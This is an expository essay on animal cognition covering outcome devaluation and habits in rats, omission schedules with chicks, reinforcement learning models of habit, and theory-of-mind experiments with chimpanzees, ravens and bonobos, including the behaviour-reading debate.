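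It is also questionable whether such learning and understanding are rival explanations. The theory explains transfer by supposing that the animal represents something general, such as support, behind many different appearances. An animal that uses this to deal with an unfamiliar tube is applying a causal relation to something that looks different, and understanding was supposed to consist of that ability. Calling the process associative means that the animal acquired its knowledge by correcting predictions, and a child may well learn much of its physics that way. Halina herself suggests that the truth may be a hybrid. She wants researchers to consider more than two explanations and to study animals' errors as well as their successes, rather than spend their time ruling out unlimited associative learning.

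The account's claim that knowledge of support comes from handling things could still be tested. If it is right, rooks that grow up with few loose objects should do worse on the tubes than rooks that grow up with many, even after equal practice with the apparatus. A clear difference would show that the knowledge depends on experience, but not that the better birds were merely associating, because an animal that reasons about causes also has to find out what falls and what doesn't.

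## How can one test whether an animal acts for the sake of the result?

Experiments with traps and tubes rest on the assumption that the animal pushes the food because it wants to eat it and expects the push to bring it out, but the push could also be a habit. A rat that has often found food after pressing a lever may press because it expects food, or because the sight of the lever now triggers pressing regardless of the result. Both explanations predict the same behaviour as long as the rat stays hungry and pressing still produces food.

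In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a way to test whether an animal acts for the sake of the result, and they later defended it in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). They hold that an action deserves an intentional explanation only if experiments show that it depends on both a belief that the action causes a certain outcome and a desire for that outcome. Philosophers use "intentional" for any mental state that is about something, as a belief that it will rain is about rain (Allen 2001, *Intentionality*), whereas in everyday speech it means "on purpose".

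Observation alone cannot show whether an action meets these conditions. Heyes and Dickinson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say we need to know "what the animal would have done if its circumstances had been different". An experimenter can test for the desire by changing what the outcome is worth to the animal, and for the belief by changing what the action causes.

### Spoiling the food

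The test for desire is called outcome devaluation. First, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then, with no lever present, the rat eats some pellets and gets an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After several such pairings, it eats fewer pellets. Finally, the rat can press the lever again, but pressing no longer produces pellets.

The lever has to be absent during the second step because a rat that pressed, ate and fell ill might learn not to press through ordinary operant conditioning. The third step has to be unrewarded for a similar reason. If pellets arrived, the rat would learn during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Without them, it can hold back only by combining two things it learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that the pellets are bad.

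Any rat eventually stops pressing a lever that gives nothing, so the test also needs a comparison. Christopher Adams and Dickinson ran the original experiments in 1981. Rats that had fallen ill after eating the pellets pressed less than rats that had experienced the pellets and the illness at separate times, according to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. But the ill rats might have come to dislike food in general, or the box where they used to get it. *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019) explains that Adams and Dickinson addressed this by using two kinds of pellet, one that the rat earned by pressing and another that arrived whatever the rat did. Pairing the earned kind with illness reduced pressing more than pairing the free kind with illness, although both had arrived in the same box.

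Researchers can also make a food less attractive by letting the animal fill up on it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice drank one flavour of a liquid food for 45 minutes before the test. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking another flavour. They drank about the same amount of each flavour, so fullness alone cannot explain the difference.

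### A rat may need to taste the food again

Heyes and Dickinson warn that the test can easily fail to detect a desire. Rats that learned to work for sugar solution while hungry may not change their behaviour when they are made thirsty instead, even if they were working for the solution. Dickinson and Dawson found that rats adjust to this switch only if they have already tried the solution and the food pellets while thirsty. Until then, they apparently don't know what the solution is worth to them when they are thirsty.

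Similarly, Balleine and Dickinson found that rats made ill once after drinking sucrose pressed less only if they tasted the sucrose again before the test. They call this incentive learning. But Robert Rescorla found that rats cut back without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the results differed because of how close the action was to the food. In their earlier experiments, the rats had to press a lever and then push open a panel to reach the food, whereas Rescorla's rats had no panel.

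In one experiment, researchers trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for sucrose. Half the rats pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and the other half did the reverse. Eight rats got an injection that made them ill straight after drinking the sucrose. The other eight got it six hours later, when it had much less effect on the value of the sucrose. In an unrewarded test the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the other rats did, but the first action just as much. In a second experiment, all the rats fell ill straight after training, and then some tasted sucrose again while others had only water. Those that tasted sucrose performed the first action less than those that had water, but both groups performed the second action about equally.

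The same rat can therefore pass and fail the test within one short sequence. Balleine and colleagues attribute the quick change in the later action to classical conditioning. On this view, the things a rat sees and touches just before eating attract it because of the food, and they lose that attraction when the food loses its value. A rat might then stop pressing a lever because the lever has become unappealing, without expecting pressing to produce anything. This makes a drop in the earlier action better evidence that the rat acts for the result. It is also why Heyes and Dickinson could not rely on devaluation alone.

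### How an action becomes a habit

Even in the 1981 experiments, the rats continued to press somewhat after devaluation, and Adams and Dickinson speculated that this remaining pressing was habit. In 1982 Adams reported that the amount of training mattered. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the pellets were devalued, but rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as rats whose pellets had not been devalued.

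Many psychologists explain this by two systems. A goal-directed system selects actions by their expected results, while a habit system links a situation directly to a response, and the link strengthens each time a reward follows. With enough repetition, the habit system controls the behaviour. Researchers in this field define a habit as a response that continues even when its outcome has lost its value, so a daily morning run is not necessarily a habit in this sense.

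Repetition does not reliably have this effect, though. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* cites many studies in which well-practised actions remained sensitive to devaluation. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, 44 rats with at least 100 training sessions still pressed less for alcohol after drinking some beforehand. But in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats became insensitive to devaluation with very little training. The lever slid into the cage at the start of each trial, and the rats were sensitive after one session but insensitive after six, probably because the lever's arrival was such a clear cue to press.

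Dickinson has suggested that a rat that presses fast and steadily loses track of the difference pressing makes, because it hardly ever finds out what happens when it doesn't press. The effect of reward schedules fits this idea. Rats tend to stay sensitive to the result when food depends on the number of presses, because pressing faster brings more food. They become insensitive more readily when food becomes available only after a certain time, because extra presses then gain them little.

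In 2011, Klossek and colleagues found a similar effect in young children. The children learned two actions, each of which played a different cartoon clip. One group could choose between the actions throughout training, while the other had only one available at a time. After watching one of the clips until they tired of it, the first group mostly chose the action for the other clip, but the second group used both actions about equally. Both groups had practised each action equally often, so the amount of practice cannot explain why only the second group behaved habitually.

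### Failures to train habits into people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that extra practice could produce habits in adults. Their 31 participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, one group for one day and the other for three days. Each participant then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. In a test without rewards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

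de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe five attempts to produce such a shift, all of which failed. Two of them used Tricomi's task. In another, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists, after either 2 or 33 training trials with each signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there. More practice did not make the students more likely to go on pressing for the disconnected wrist. Dogs in the earlier avoidance experiments had kept jumping long after the danger was over, but nobody could tell them that it was.

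Two later teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also repeated Tricomi's experiment and found no effect of extra training. Most of their participants barely changed their behaviour after eating their fill, whichever group they were in. Both teams suggested that the task created habits so quickly that one day of training was enough.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer a less surprising explanation. Someone who is full of a snack may still want to earn some for later, in which case pressing for it would be goal-directed. The researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds, each of which added to the participant's pay. After training, they announced that one of the two pictures would now reduce that pay. All 107 participants included in the analysis had learned which picture went with which signal.

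Both groups pressed much less for the picture that now cost them money. A statistical analysis sorted participants by how much they had adjusted, and the more sensitive group included 31 of the 55 people with one day's training and 40 of the 52 with three days', so longer training had, if anything, made people less habitual. People who still rated the losing picture as fairly pleasant also tended to adjust less (a correlation of 0.32), and the researchers found weaker correlations of the same kind in Pool's and Gera's data. The correlations are modest, so poor devaluation probably accounts for only some of the apparent habits. Even so, continued responding is not evidence of habit until the experimenter has checked that the outcome lost its value for that individual.

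People do form the kind of habits studied in the laboratory. When experiments forced participants to respond very quickly, they made the old response, but the same people responded according to the new value when they had more time. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think that adults in ordinary tests notice the habit and override it. If so, passing the test does not rule out a strong habit.

### Food that runs away

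An experimenter can test whether an animal believes that its action brings food by arranging for the action to stop bringing it. On an omission schedule, the animal's natural response prevents the reward, and withholding the response produces it. An animal that responds because it believes responding brings food should stop when that belief proves false.

Heyes and Dickinson's example comes from Hershberger (1986), *An approach through the looking-glass*. Hershberger put hungry four-day-old chicks in a straight alley with a familiar food cup. Photocells tracked each chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction. For 20 chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did. If a chick started 7.6 cm from the cup and walked 5 cm towards it, the cup moved 10 cm away, leaving the chick 12.6 cm from it. If the chick instead walked 7.6 cm away, the cup followed for 15.2 cm and caught up. For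 another 20 chicks, the cup moved only half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking a little farther than usual.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with up to a minute per trial to reach the cup. For half of each group only the cup moved, and for the other half the walls around the chick moved with the cup.

| What moved | Trials on which chicks reached a cup that moved twice as far | Trials on which chicks reached a cup that moved half as far |
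|---|---|---|
| The cup and its surroundings | 22% | 94% |
| The cup alone | 35% | 99% |

When Hershberger turned the motor off at the end, all four groups reached the cup on at least 96% of trials. The chicks with the fast-moving cup had therefore been hungry enough and able to walk well enough, but had kept driving the cup away by chasing it.

Hershberger designed the experiment to test a theory of William Powers's, not to study beliefs. Powers proposed that animals act to reduce the difference between what they see and what they intend to see. On this theory, a chick selects the food cup as something to bring closer and automatically walks towards it, which works only if walking towards things brings them nearer.

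An animal may approach a signal for food even if approaching has never earned it food. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, force-fed chicks from hatching so that they had never been rewarded for approaching food. On an omission schedule, the chicks still approached a lighted key that signalled food or water and made feeding or drinking movements at it. They ignored the light when it signalled sand. These chicks could hardly have learned that approaching gets food, so something about the signal's link with food must have drawn them.

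### Allen and Bekoff's objections

Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff thought that Heyes and Dickinson had concluded too much from such failures. The chicks got food on roughly 30% of trials, and an animal might go on believing that approaching the food works if it works that often, just as people keep many beliefs that prove right less often.

Heyes and Dickinson replied with the record of a single pigeon. The pigeon pecked at a light that had regularly come before food. Then the experimenters withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. The pecking died out, food followed the light again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Conditioning predicts the return to pecking, since the light becomes attractive again as soon as food follows it, but a belief that pecking causes food does not, because the bird had just been getting food without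 pecking.

This is a good answer for the pigeon, and Heyes and Dickinson say that omission schedules tend to produce such cycles. It applies less clearly to the chicks. When only the cup moved, they improved and then got worse, but Hershberger explained this differently. A piece of glittery tape marked the spot where chick and cup would meet, and the chicks learned to walk to the tape and turn round to eat. As they got better at this, they began to turn too early, saw the cup, and chased it.

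Allen and Bekoff also objected that no belief can be tested alone, because an animal that fails may have had some other belief or desire the experimenter overlooked. Heyes and Dickinson agreed, citing their own example of the thirsty rats, but they worried more that a determined defender can always rescue the claim that an animal has beliefs. People are tempted to see purpose even in a sunflower that turns to the light. Heyes and Dickinson argued that finding a purpose in a rat's behaviour means little unless someone can say what evidence would count against it.

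The hardest disagreement is about behaviour that a belief causes but does not justify. A person who believes there is a bear outside the tent may start to sweat, though not as a means to anything. Allen and Bekoff thought that animals' beliefs might also show themselves in behaviour that fails both tests. Heyes and Dickinson accept that this could happen but ask how anyone would tell such behaviour from a reaction with no belief behind it. Showing that the behaviour suits the animal's natural surroundings does not settle the question, because evolution can also fit a mindless reaction to those surroundings. Behaviour caused by a belief should differ from a mindless reaction only where the usual rules no longer hold, as in Hershberger's alley.

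That seems right as advice about evidence, but states that never guide an action in this way may still be about something. Allen compares the study of intentionality to early work on gold. Chemists who had defined gold by its colour and density before comparing many samples would have settled by definition what they needed to find out. Heyes and Dickinson's criteria are best read as a demanding way to identify clear cases rather than as a definition of intentionality.

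### Was the belief missing or the impulse too strong?

A chick that runs after the cup could have some grasp of what would work, but an urge to approach food that overpowers it. Many people likewise know that reversing a trailer requires steering the opposite way from usual, yet still turn the wheel the wrong way. The same may be true of Sheba, the chimpanzee who kept pointing at the fuller dish of candies.

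One of Hershberger's chicks gives some evidence for this. Chick No. 3 was in the hardest condition, in which the chick's whole surroundings moved, yet it reached the food on 54 of its last 60 trials. It stood facing the side wall with its neck stretched up, stepped sideways until the glittery tape was in front of it, then lowered its head and ate. If it looked down too soon, it chased the cup like all the others, but it soon gave up and went back to sidestepping.

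At least one chick could learn a movement that worked, but the sight of the cup could still override it, so a failed trial does not necessarily show that a chick had learned nothing about how to get the food. But chick No. 3 may have learned only to sidestep until the tape appeared, without any idea that its steps brought the cup closer. An experimenter could test this further by hiding the food behind a screen or using chicks that are less hungry. Either change should weaken the impulse to approach the cup, which should help a chick that knows how to get the food but leave one without that knowledge wandering about.

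Either way, the chicks' running after the cup did not depend on a belief that it would get them food, or they would have stopped. The result doesn't show whether the same chicks could act on such a belief when doing something else. Lever pressing in rats suggests that one animal can have both reactions to food and actions it performs in order to get food.

### Stored values and calculated values

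Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from rewards, has a precise version of the contrast between habits and goal-directed actions. A model-free agent stores a single number for each action, Q(a), and adjusts it after each result:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α × (r − Q(a))

Here r is the reward the agent has just received and α is a learning rate. The agent learns from error, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, but about an action instead of a cue. The number reflects how rewarding the action has been in the past, but not what the reward was.

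A model-based agent stores what each action leads to and how much each outcome is worth at present, and works out the value of the action when it needs to choose:

Q(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o after action a, U(o) is the current worth of that outcome, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes.

Suppose pressing a lever gives sucrose half the time and pulling a chain gives grain half the time. The agent values sucrose at 10 and grain at 8. After long training, both kinds of agent value the lever at about 5 and the chain at about 4, so both prefer the lever. Then sucrose makes the agent ill while it is away from the lever, and the value of sucrose drops to 0.

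| After the sucrose is spoiled | Lever | Chain | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value | 5 | 4 | Lever |
| Calculated value | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | Chain |

The model-free agent still prefers the lever because it updates an action's stored value only when it takes that action, and it has not pressed the lever since the sucrose went bad. If the test delivered food, the agent would soon learn to prefer the chain. With α at 0.2, two presses that earned nothing of value would lower the lever's stored value to 3.2, while the chain would still earn grain. In an unrewarded test, both stored values fall as the agent tries the actions, but they would fall in the same way if the sucrose were still good. Only the model-based agent behaves differently from the start because the sucrose went bad.

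The formulas also explain incentive learning. A rat may remember accurately what the lever produces but still use an old value for U because it has not yet tasted the sucrose again. It would then press the lever as a rat acting from habit would.

An agent may rely on stored values because calculation takes time. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* presents a model in which the agent calculates only when the likely gain is worth the delay. As practice makes the stored values more reliable, the agent has less to gain from calculating and stops doing it. To compare moderate with extensive training, the researchers simulated a rat that pressed a lever and then went to the food tray for a reward whose value later changed from 1 to −1. The model gives a reason for the shift that Adams saw, but it has more trouble explaining why some rats stay sensitive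 to the reward's value after 100 sessions.

### How little an animal needs to know to pass

The model-based agent in the example passes the devaluation test with two probabilities and two values. It has no model of how a lever works, and it could not apply what it learned if someone replaced the lever with a button. A rat that passes has shown that its pressing depends on what this lever produces and on what that food is now worth. This is more than a fixed response to a cue, but it shows knowledge of only one relation in one place. To credit the rat with wider understanding, an experimenter would need a transfer test, such as one with a new device that produces food in the same way.

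Devaluation rules out the idea that a situation triggers the response regardless of the outcome, but it does not rule out association in general. A rat capable of unlimited associative learning could link pressing with pellets and pellets with illness, then combine the two links without anything we would call reasoning.

Failing the test is also evidence only about the action tested. A smoker who knows what cigarettes do may light one without thinking after dinner, and would fail a test on that action. Likewise, a rat that keeps pressing for spoiled pellets after 500 presses may still know where the pellets come from, even though that knowledge no longer controls its pressing.

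## Can a test separate knowing what others see from predicting what they will do?

An experimenter can change what food is worth to a rat without changing anything the rat sees when it presses the lever, but can't do quite the same with what another animal sees. To stop a rival from seeing food, the experimenter has to turn the rival's head, shut a door or put up a screen, and the subject can notice any of these. If the subject behaves as though it knows what the rival sees, it may only have learned what rivals do when their heads point that way.

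This makes understanding of other minds the hardest thing to test with new situations. Every new situation must still contain some sign of what the other animal sees, because without one even a subject that understood seeing perfectly could not tell.

### Food that only one chimpanzee can see

Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states to others "theory of mind" or "mind-reading". Early experiments suggested that chimpanzees had little of this ability. They begged from a person facing them rather than one with her back turned, but were as likely to beg from someone with a bucket over his head as from someone without one. Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello thought the begging task might be unsuitable, since chimpanzees usually compete for food and aren't used to others helping them get it.

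Hare, Call and colleagues, in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000), therefore had pairs of chimpanzees, one dominant and one subordinate, compete for food. The two waited on opposite sides of a middle room, looking in under partly raised doors, while a person put down two pieces of food. The dominant took virtually all the food it could see and reach. In some trials, a barrier hid one piece from the dominant but not from the subordinate, and subordinates went for that piece much more often than for the one both could see. Subordinates had a small head start, so they were not simply avoiding whichever piece the dominant was walking towards.

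A second set of experiments tested whether subordinates took into account what the dominant had seen earlier. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, put one piece of fruit on the subordinate's side of one of two cloth bags. The subordinate always watched this and could see whether the dominant was watching too.

| Condition | What the dominant saw |
|---|---|
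| Uninformed | Nothing, because its door was shut |
| Control for uninformed | The food going behind a bag |
| Misinformed | The food going behind one bag, but not its later move to the other |
| Control for misinformed | Both the hiding and the move |

Nine subordinates took part in 33 pairings, each with 16 trials. When a subordinate had to choose, it faced the same scene in every condition, with two bags, food behind one, and a closed door opposite. Yet subordinates got more food when the dominant was uninformed or misinformed. In each comparison with a control, eight of the nine showed a difference, all in the predicted direction. Performance did not change over the sessions, which counts against learning during the experiment. On some control trials, the subordinate spent the full 30 seconds in its own cage, staring at the dominant's door.

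In another experiment, one dominant watched the food being hidden, and sometimes a different dominant replaced it before the competition began. Subordinates got more food against the replacement, so they had kept track of which individual had watched. They did less well when two pieces were hidden and the dominant had seen only one of them being hidden, and they showed no reliable preference for the piece it hadn't seen hidden. Hare and colleagues attribute this to the changed nature of the competition. There is some evidence for that explanation, although it sounds like an excuse. In *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation* (2007), Braeuer, Call and Tomasello found that the space in which the animals compete is critical to whether they show the skill at all.

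### The logical problem

Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues argue that these results don't show that chimpanzees know what others see. A chimpanzee can't observe another's seeing, so it has to infer it from cues such as where the other's eyes point and whether anything stands in the way. But the same cues predict what the other will do. A subordinate that has learned that dominants go for food in a clear line from their eyes can avoid that food without any concept of seeing. The mind-reading explanation already requires the subordinate to notice these cues and know what behaviour goes with them, so adding that it attributes a mental state seems to explain nothing more. Researchers call this the logical problem, and the view that the animal doesn't attribute mental states is the behaviour-reading hypothesis.

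The philosopher Robert Lurz thinks the difficulty is general. In a passage that *Three Responses to the Logical Problem* quotes, he holds that every mind-reading hypothesis has a complementary behaviour-reading one. Cameron Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* (2014), sets out Lurz's recipe for producing it. Here it is with the misinformed dominant as the example:

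1. State the mind-reading hypothesis, in which one animal predicts another's behaviour from its mental state. The subordinate expects the dominant to go to the first bag because the dominant saw the food go there and didn't see it move.
2. Find the observable grounds on which the first animal would have to attribute that state. The dominant's eyes had a clear line to the food as it went behind the first bag, and its door was shut during the move.
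3. Replace the mental state with those grounds. The subordinate expects the dominant to go to the first bag because that is where its eyes last had a clear line to the food.

An animal that knows what others see and one that only predicts what they will do would make the same choices. The prediction-only explanation also covers the experiment with two dominants, because the newcomer had never had a direct line of sight to the food. In any field of animal research, many processes can produce the same behaviour, but here a sceptic can state the competing explanation before the experiment starts.

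The behaviour-reader in step 3 has to remember which individual had a clear line to which piece of food, and when. A chimpanzee could not pass these experiments using only a narrow association, such as one between a raised door and a lost banana, so the dispute is between two fairly sophisticated abilities.

### Goggles, masks and barriers

In 1998 Cecilia Heyes proposed a way round the problem, now known as the goggles test. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles, one that it can see through and one that it can't. From the outside, they differ only in the colour of their rims. Two people then put on one pair each, and the chimpanzee can beg for food from either. It has never watched anybody else wearing the goggles, so it has had no chance to learn how wearers behave. If it begs from the person who can see, it has presumably drawn on its own experience of looking through that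 pair.

Povinelli's group tried this using buckets with visors, and the chimpanzees failed. *The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015) reported mixed results from a sanctuary in Uganda. In the first experiment, 25 chimpanzees found out whether they could see through a mask, and then an experimenter held one to her face and turned towards one of two toys. The chimpanzees looked at the correct side in about 60% of trials, whether or not they had been able to see through the mask. Human infants of 18 months had done better in a similar test with blindfolds.

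In the second experiment, a chimpanzee could steal food from one of two boxes, but the experimenter pulled the food away if she saw a hand. One box had an opaque lid. The other had a lid with a screen that the chimpanzee had seen through while the lid was open. Once the lid was shut, the screen looked opaque from the chimpanzee's side, but the experimenter could still see through it. Eighteen chimpanzees chose the opaque box about 56% of the time, which is 13 or 14 choices in 24, where guessing would give 12. They had no preference when nobody was watching. The effect was small, but it was no larger when the second lid was plainly transparent, so its size may have had more to do with the game than with having to infer from experience what the experimenter could see.

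In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), Kano, Krupenye and colleagues used the goggles idea in a false-belief test, which checks whether a subject expects someone to act on a belief that is no longer true. They let 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans experience a white cloth barrier up close. Up close, the barrier was see-through for 24 apes and opaque for the other 23, but the two versions looked identical from a distance.

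Every ape then watched the same video while a device tracked its eyes. A man saw an ape-like character hide an object in one of two boxes, then went behind the barrier. The character moved the object to the other box and then took it away. The man came back and reached out between the boxes for six seconds. An ape that thought the barrier was opaque should have expected him to search the first box, while one that thought he could see through it should have expected no particular search, because he would know the object was gone.

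The researchers scored each ape's looking as

(time on first box − time on second box) / (time on both)

Thirty apes looked at at least one of the two boxes. The 13 that knew the barrier as opaque looked reliably longer at the first box, while the 17 that knew it as see-through showed no reliable preference. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.033). Eleven of the 13 had not met this version of the test in an earlier study. Their average score was 0.52, meaning they spent about 76% of their looking time on the first box.

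A rule such as "people search where they last saw things happen" can't explain this, since both groups watched the same actions. But the result is not strong, because the groups did not differ in which box they looked at first, and 17 apes looked at neither. Researchers have also had trouble getting human adults and infants to pass the same version of the looking test. Kano and colleagues suspect that their dramatic videos held the apes' attention better. They may be right, but the test is still an uncertain measure, because people often fail it despite certainly having the ability it is meant to detect.

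### Ravens and an open peephole

Ravens hide food and steal each other's stores, so they have good reason to care about being watched. In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) tested whether ravens take account of being watched when they can't see the other bird's eyes. They gave ten hand-raised ravens food in one of two adjoining rooms, with another raven next door. When the window covers between the rooms were open, the ravens hid their food faster than when the covers were shut, and went back less often to improve the hiding place, which would have shown a watching rival where the food was.

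Each raven then learned to look through a peephole in a cover, watch a person hide cheese in the next room, and go in to find it. One raven was afraid of the peepholes and dropped out. *An avian perspective on simulating other minds* compares these peepholes to Heyes's goggles. For the test, the researchers shut the covers, opened one peephole and left the next room empty except for a hidden loudspeaker, which played a raven's calls and wingbeats.

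With a peephole open, the nine ravens hid their food faster and improved their hiding places less often than when the covers and peepholes were all shut. They had not seen another raven use a peephole, and they had no rival's head to watch. Their behaviour did not differ reliably from when the window was open, though nine birds are too few to show that they behaved the same in both conditions.

The design has a gap because two things changed at once. With everything shut, the sounds came from a live raven, and with the peephole open, they came from a recording. Bugnyar and colleagues answer that odd sounds should have made the birds cautious in general, but the birds kept hiding food and returning to look at it. This is reasonable, though playing the recording with the peepholes shut would have been better.

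An open peephole gives a view of only part of the room, and a raven that understood this should have hidden its food out of view. On average, the ravens hid food 2.78 times out of view and 1.78 times in view, but the difference was not reliable. They seem to have understood that somebody could be looking, but not to have worked out what the observer could see.

### Bonobos with a partner who didn't see

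A subordinate chimpanzee that avoids food the dominant has seen may understand that the dominant knows about it. But the subordinate can take food the dominant has not seen without understanding that the dominant is ignorant of it. It could have no view of what the dominant knows and simply see no reason to hold back. In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) wanted a test in which a partner's ignorance would itself be a reason to act.

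Three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco, sat across a table from a human partner. A second person hid food under one of three cups behind a barrier, which had a window on only some trials, so the partner couldn't always see where the food went. After the barrier was removed, the partner spent ten seconds looking over the cups and wondering aloud where the food was. A bonobo got the food if the partner found it, so it had reason to point when the partner hadn't seen the food being hidden.

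Each bonobo had 24 trials of each kind. They pointed more often and sooner for the partner who had not seen. The odds of pointing for a knowledgeable partner were about 0.29 times the odds for an ignorant one (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.67). When they pointed, they usually picked the right cup. Nyota also pointed more for an ignorant partner than when nobody was there, which suggests he was not just reaching for the food. Catherine Crockford, who has studied whether wild chimpanzees warn ignorant companions about snakes, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three bonobos showed the effect.

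The experiment was not designed to solve the logical problem. Townrow and Krupenye note that the only social cue that differed was whether the partner watched the hiding, and that a behaviour-reader could use this cue too. Two published letters raised further doubts.

Royka and Santos (2025) argue in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance* that a bonobo could point to food because it has no expectation about what its partner will do, without recognising that the partner is ignorant. They compare it to a prisoner chained in a dungeon with the key outside the window, who would bang on the window and point at the key when a stranger walked past, without any idea of what the stranger knew. A bonobo that recognised ignorance should make predictions about its partner's behaviour. It might expect the partner to look for information, or be surprised if he found the food at the first attempt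 among 50 hiding places.

In *Reply to Royka and Santos*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) agree that their experiment alone can't rule this out. They still prefer their own interpretation because other studies suggest that apes track false beliefs. One of those is the barrier experiment by Kano and colleagues, whose result is fairly fragile.

Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, points to the training. The bonobos had learned that when their partner watched the hiding, food arrived whether or not they pointed. The trials with a window closely resembled that training, so they had little reason to point. The trials with a solid barrier looked different, and a bonobo that did nothing in them got food only a third of the time. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign of learning during the test, but that doesn't rule out habits the bonobos had already formed.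 One could check by keeping the solid barrier and letting the partner peer over it. If the bonobos still pointed, they would probably be responding to the barrier.

### The recipe against the goggles

An ape that looks through a barrier experiences seeing through it, but also learns that the barrier leaves a clear line between eyes and objects. In the test, the ape could combine that fact with a rule it had already learned, that people search for a thing where they last had a clear line to it. Kano and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. A similar explanation works for the ravens, which may have learned that a peephole opens a line between the rooms and that birds at the other end of such a line steal food.

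However, this rival explanation now requires quite a lot of the chimpanzees. Karg and colleagues point out that the lid looked opaque from the chimpanzees' side. To work out that the experimenter had a clear line of sight through it, they may have had to imagine it from her side, which already looks like taking another's perspective. At the least, they had to apply what they had learned from their own experience to someone else.

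Lurz thought the goggles test did not solve the problem, and proposed a test that uses an illusion. A subordinate chimpanzee would learn that a dominant takes real yellow bananas and ignores fake orange ones. It would separately learn, from toys, that a red transparent screen makes yellow things look orange. Then it would find a yellow banana with a red screen between it and the dominant. The dominant has a clear line of sight to the banana, so a chimpanzee that tracks only lines of sight should expect him to take it, but one that understands that the banana looks orange to him should expect him to leave it.

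Lurz designed the experiment to escape his own recipe, but Buckner thinks that he stopped the recipe too early and that it still applies. Step 2 calls for all the observable grounds, and the grounds for thinking that the banana looks orange to the dominant include the red screen. The subordinate could learn from its own experience with the toys to act the same way toward a yellow thing behind a red screen as toward an orange thing in the open. It would then expect the dominant to ignore the banana, and it would not need to think about how the banana looked to him.

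### What it takes to represent seeing

Buckner takes this failure to show that the recipe itself is at fault. People recognise cows by their looks, their mooing and the smell of manure. A horse in a good cow costume, with a hidden loudspeaker and some manure, could fool almost anybody. So a sceptic could say that people never think about cows, only about a combination of looks, moos and smells, and this account would predict their behaviour at least as well. Philosophers call the difficulty of explaining why a thought is about the distant thing, and not about the nearer evidence for it, the problem of distal content.

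Anyone who doubts that chimpanzees represent seeing, rather than just line of gaze, has to explain how this differs from representing cows rather than just cow-like looks. That requires a theory of representation, and Buckner complains that neither side has been open about which theory it holds. On some theories, a chimpanzee's state represents seeing if it evolved because it kept track of what others saw, even if a single cue always triggers it.

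Buckner accepts that sceptics will find this unsatisfying and offers a stricter standard, adapted from the philosopher Fred Dretske, based on how the cues an animal uses change as it learns. An animal represents seeing if it can learn some new signs of seeing, combine them with old ones, and correct itself when they mislead, and if these changes all help it judge more accurately what others see. It doesn't have to learn every possible sign. Experimenters could test whether a subordinate learns that a blind dominant's gaze is harmless. They could also let it see the barriers from one place and the food from another, but never both together, and test whether it combines the two views to choose the safe piece.

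But all this learning might only make the animal better at tracking lines of gaze. Buckner replies that a chimpanzee has no use for lines of gaze except as evidence of seeing, because it wants to avoid a beating, and that depends on what the dominant chimpanzee sees. He admits that this argument does not work in every case. Chimpanzees choose stones for cracking nuts by weight, and Povinelli suggests that they represent only the effort of lifting. Effort matters to a chimpanzee in its own right, so its needs give us no reason to think it represents weight rather than effort.

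The appeal to needs is the weakest part of the reply. By the same reasoning, what the dominant sees matters to the subordinate only as a sign of an attack, so a sceptic could say that the aim of its learning is to predict attacks. A defender of Buckner would have to add that the dominant's seeing explains why such different cues all predict an attack. That seems right, but it is a claim about what best explains the subordinate's learning, and most of the experiments on how it learns new cues have not been done yet.

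### Is the problem special to other minds?

The recipe also works on the behaviour-reading hypothesis. Chimpanzees don't observe a line of gaze directly but work it out from the angle of the head, the position of the eyes and the location of any barriers. Replacing the line with those cues gives a third hypothetical chimpanzee, which has no notion of a line and relies on a long list of arrangements of heads and barriers. Sceptics don't take this chimpanzee seriously, presumably because the notion of a line explains why a chimpanzee treats so many different arrangements alike. Their opponents credit chimpanzees with an idea of seeing for much the same reason.

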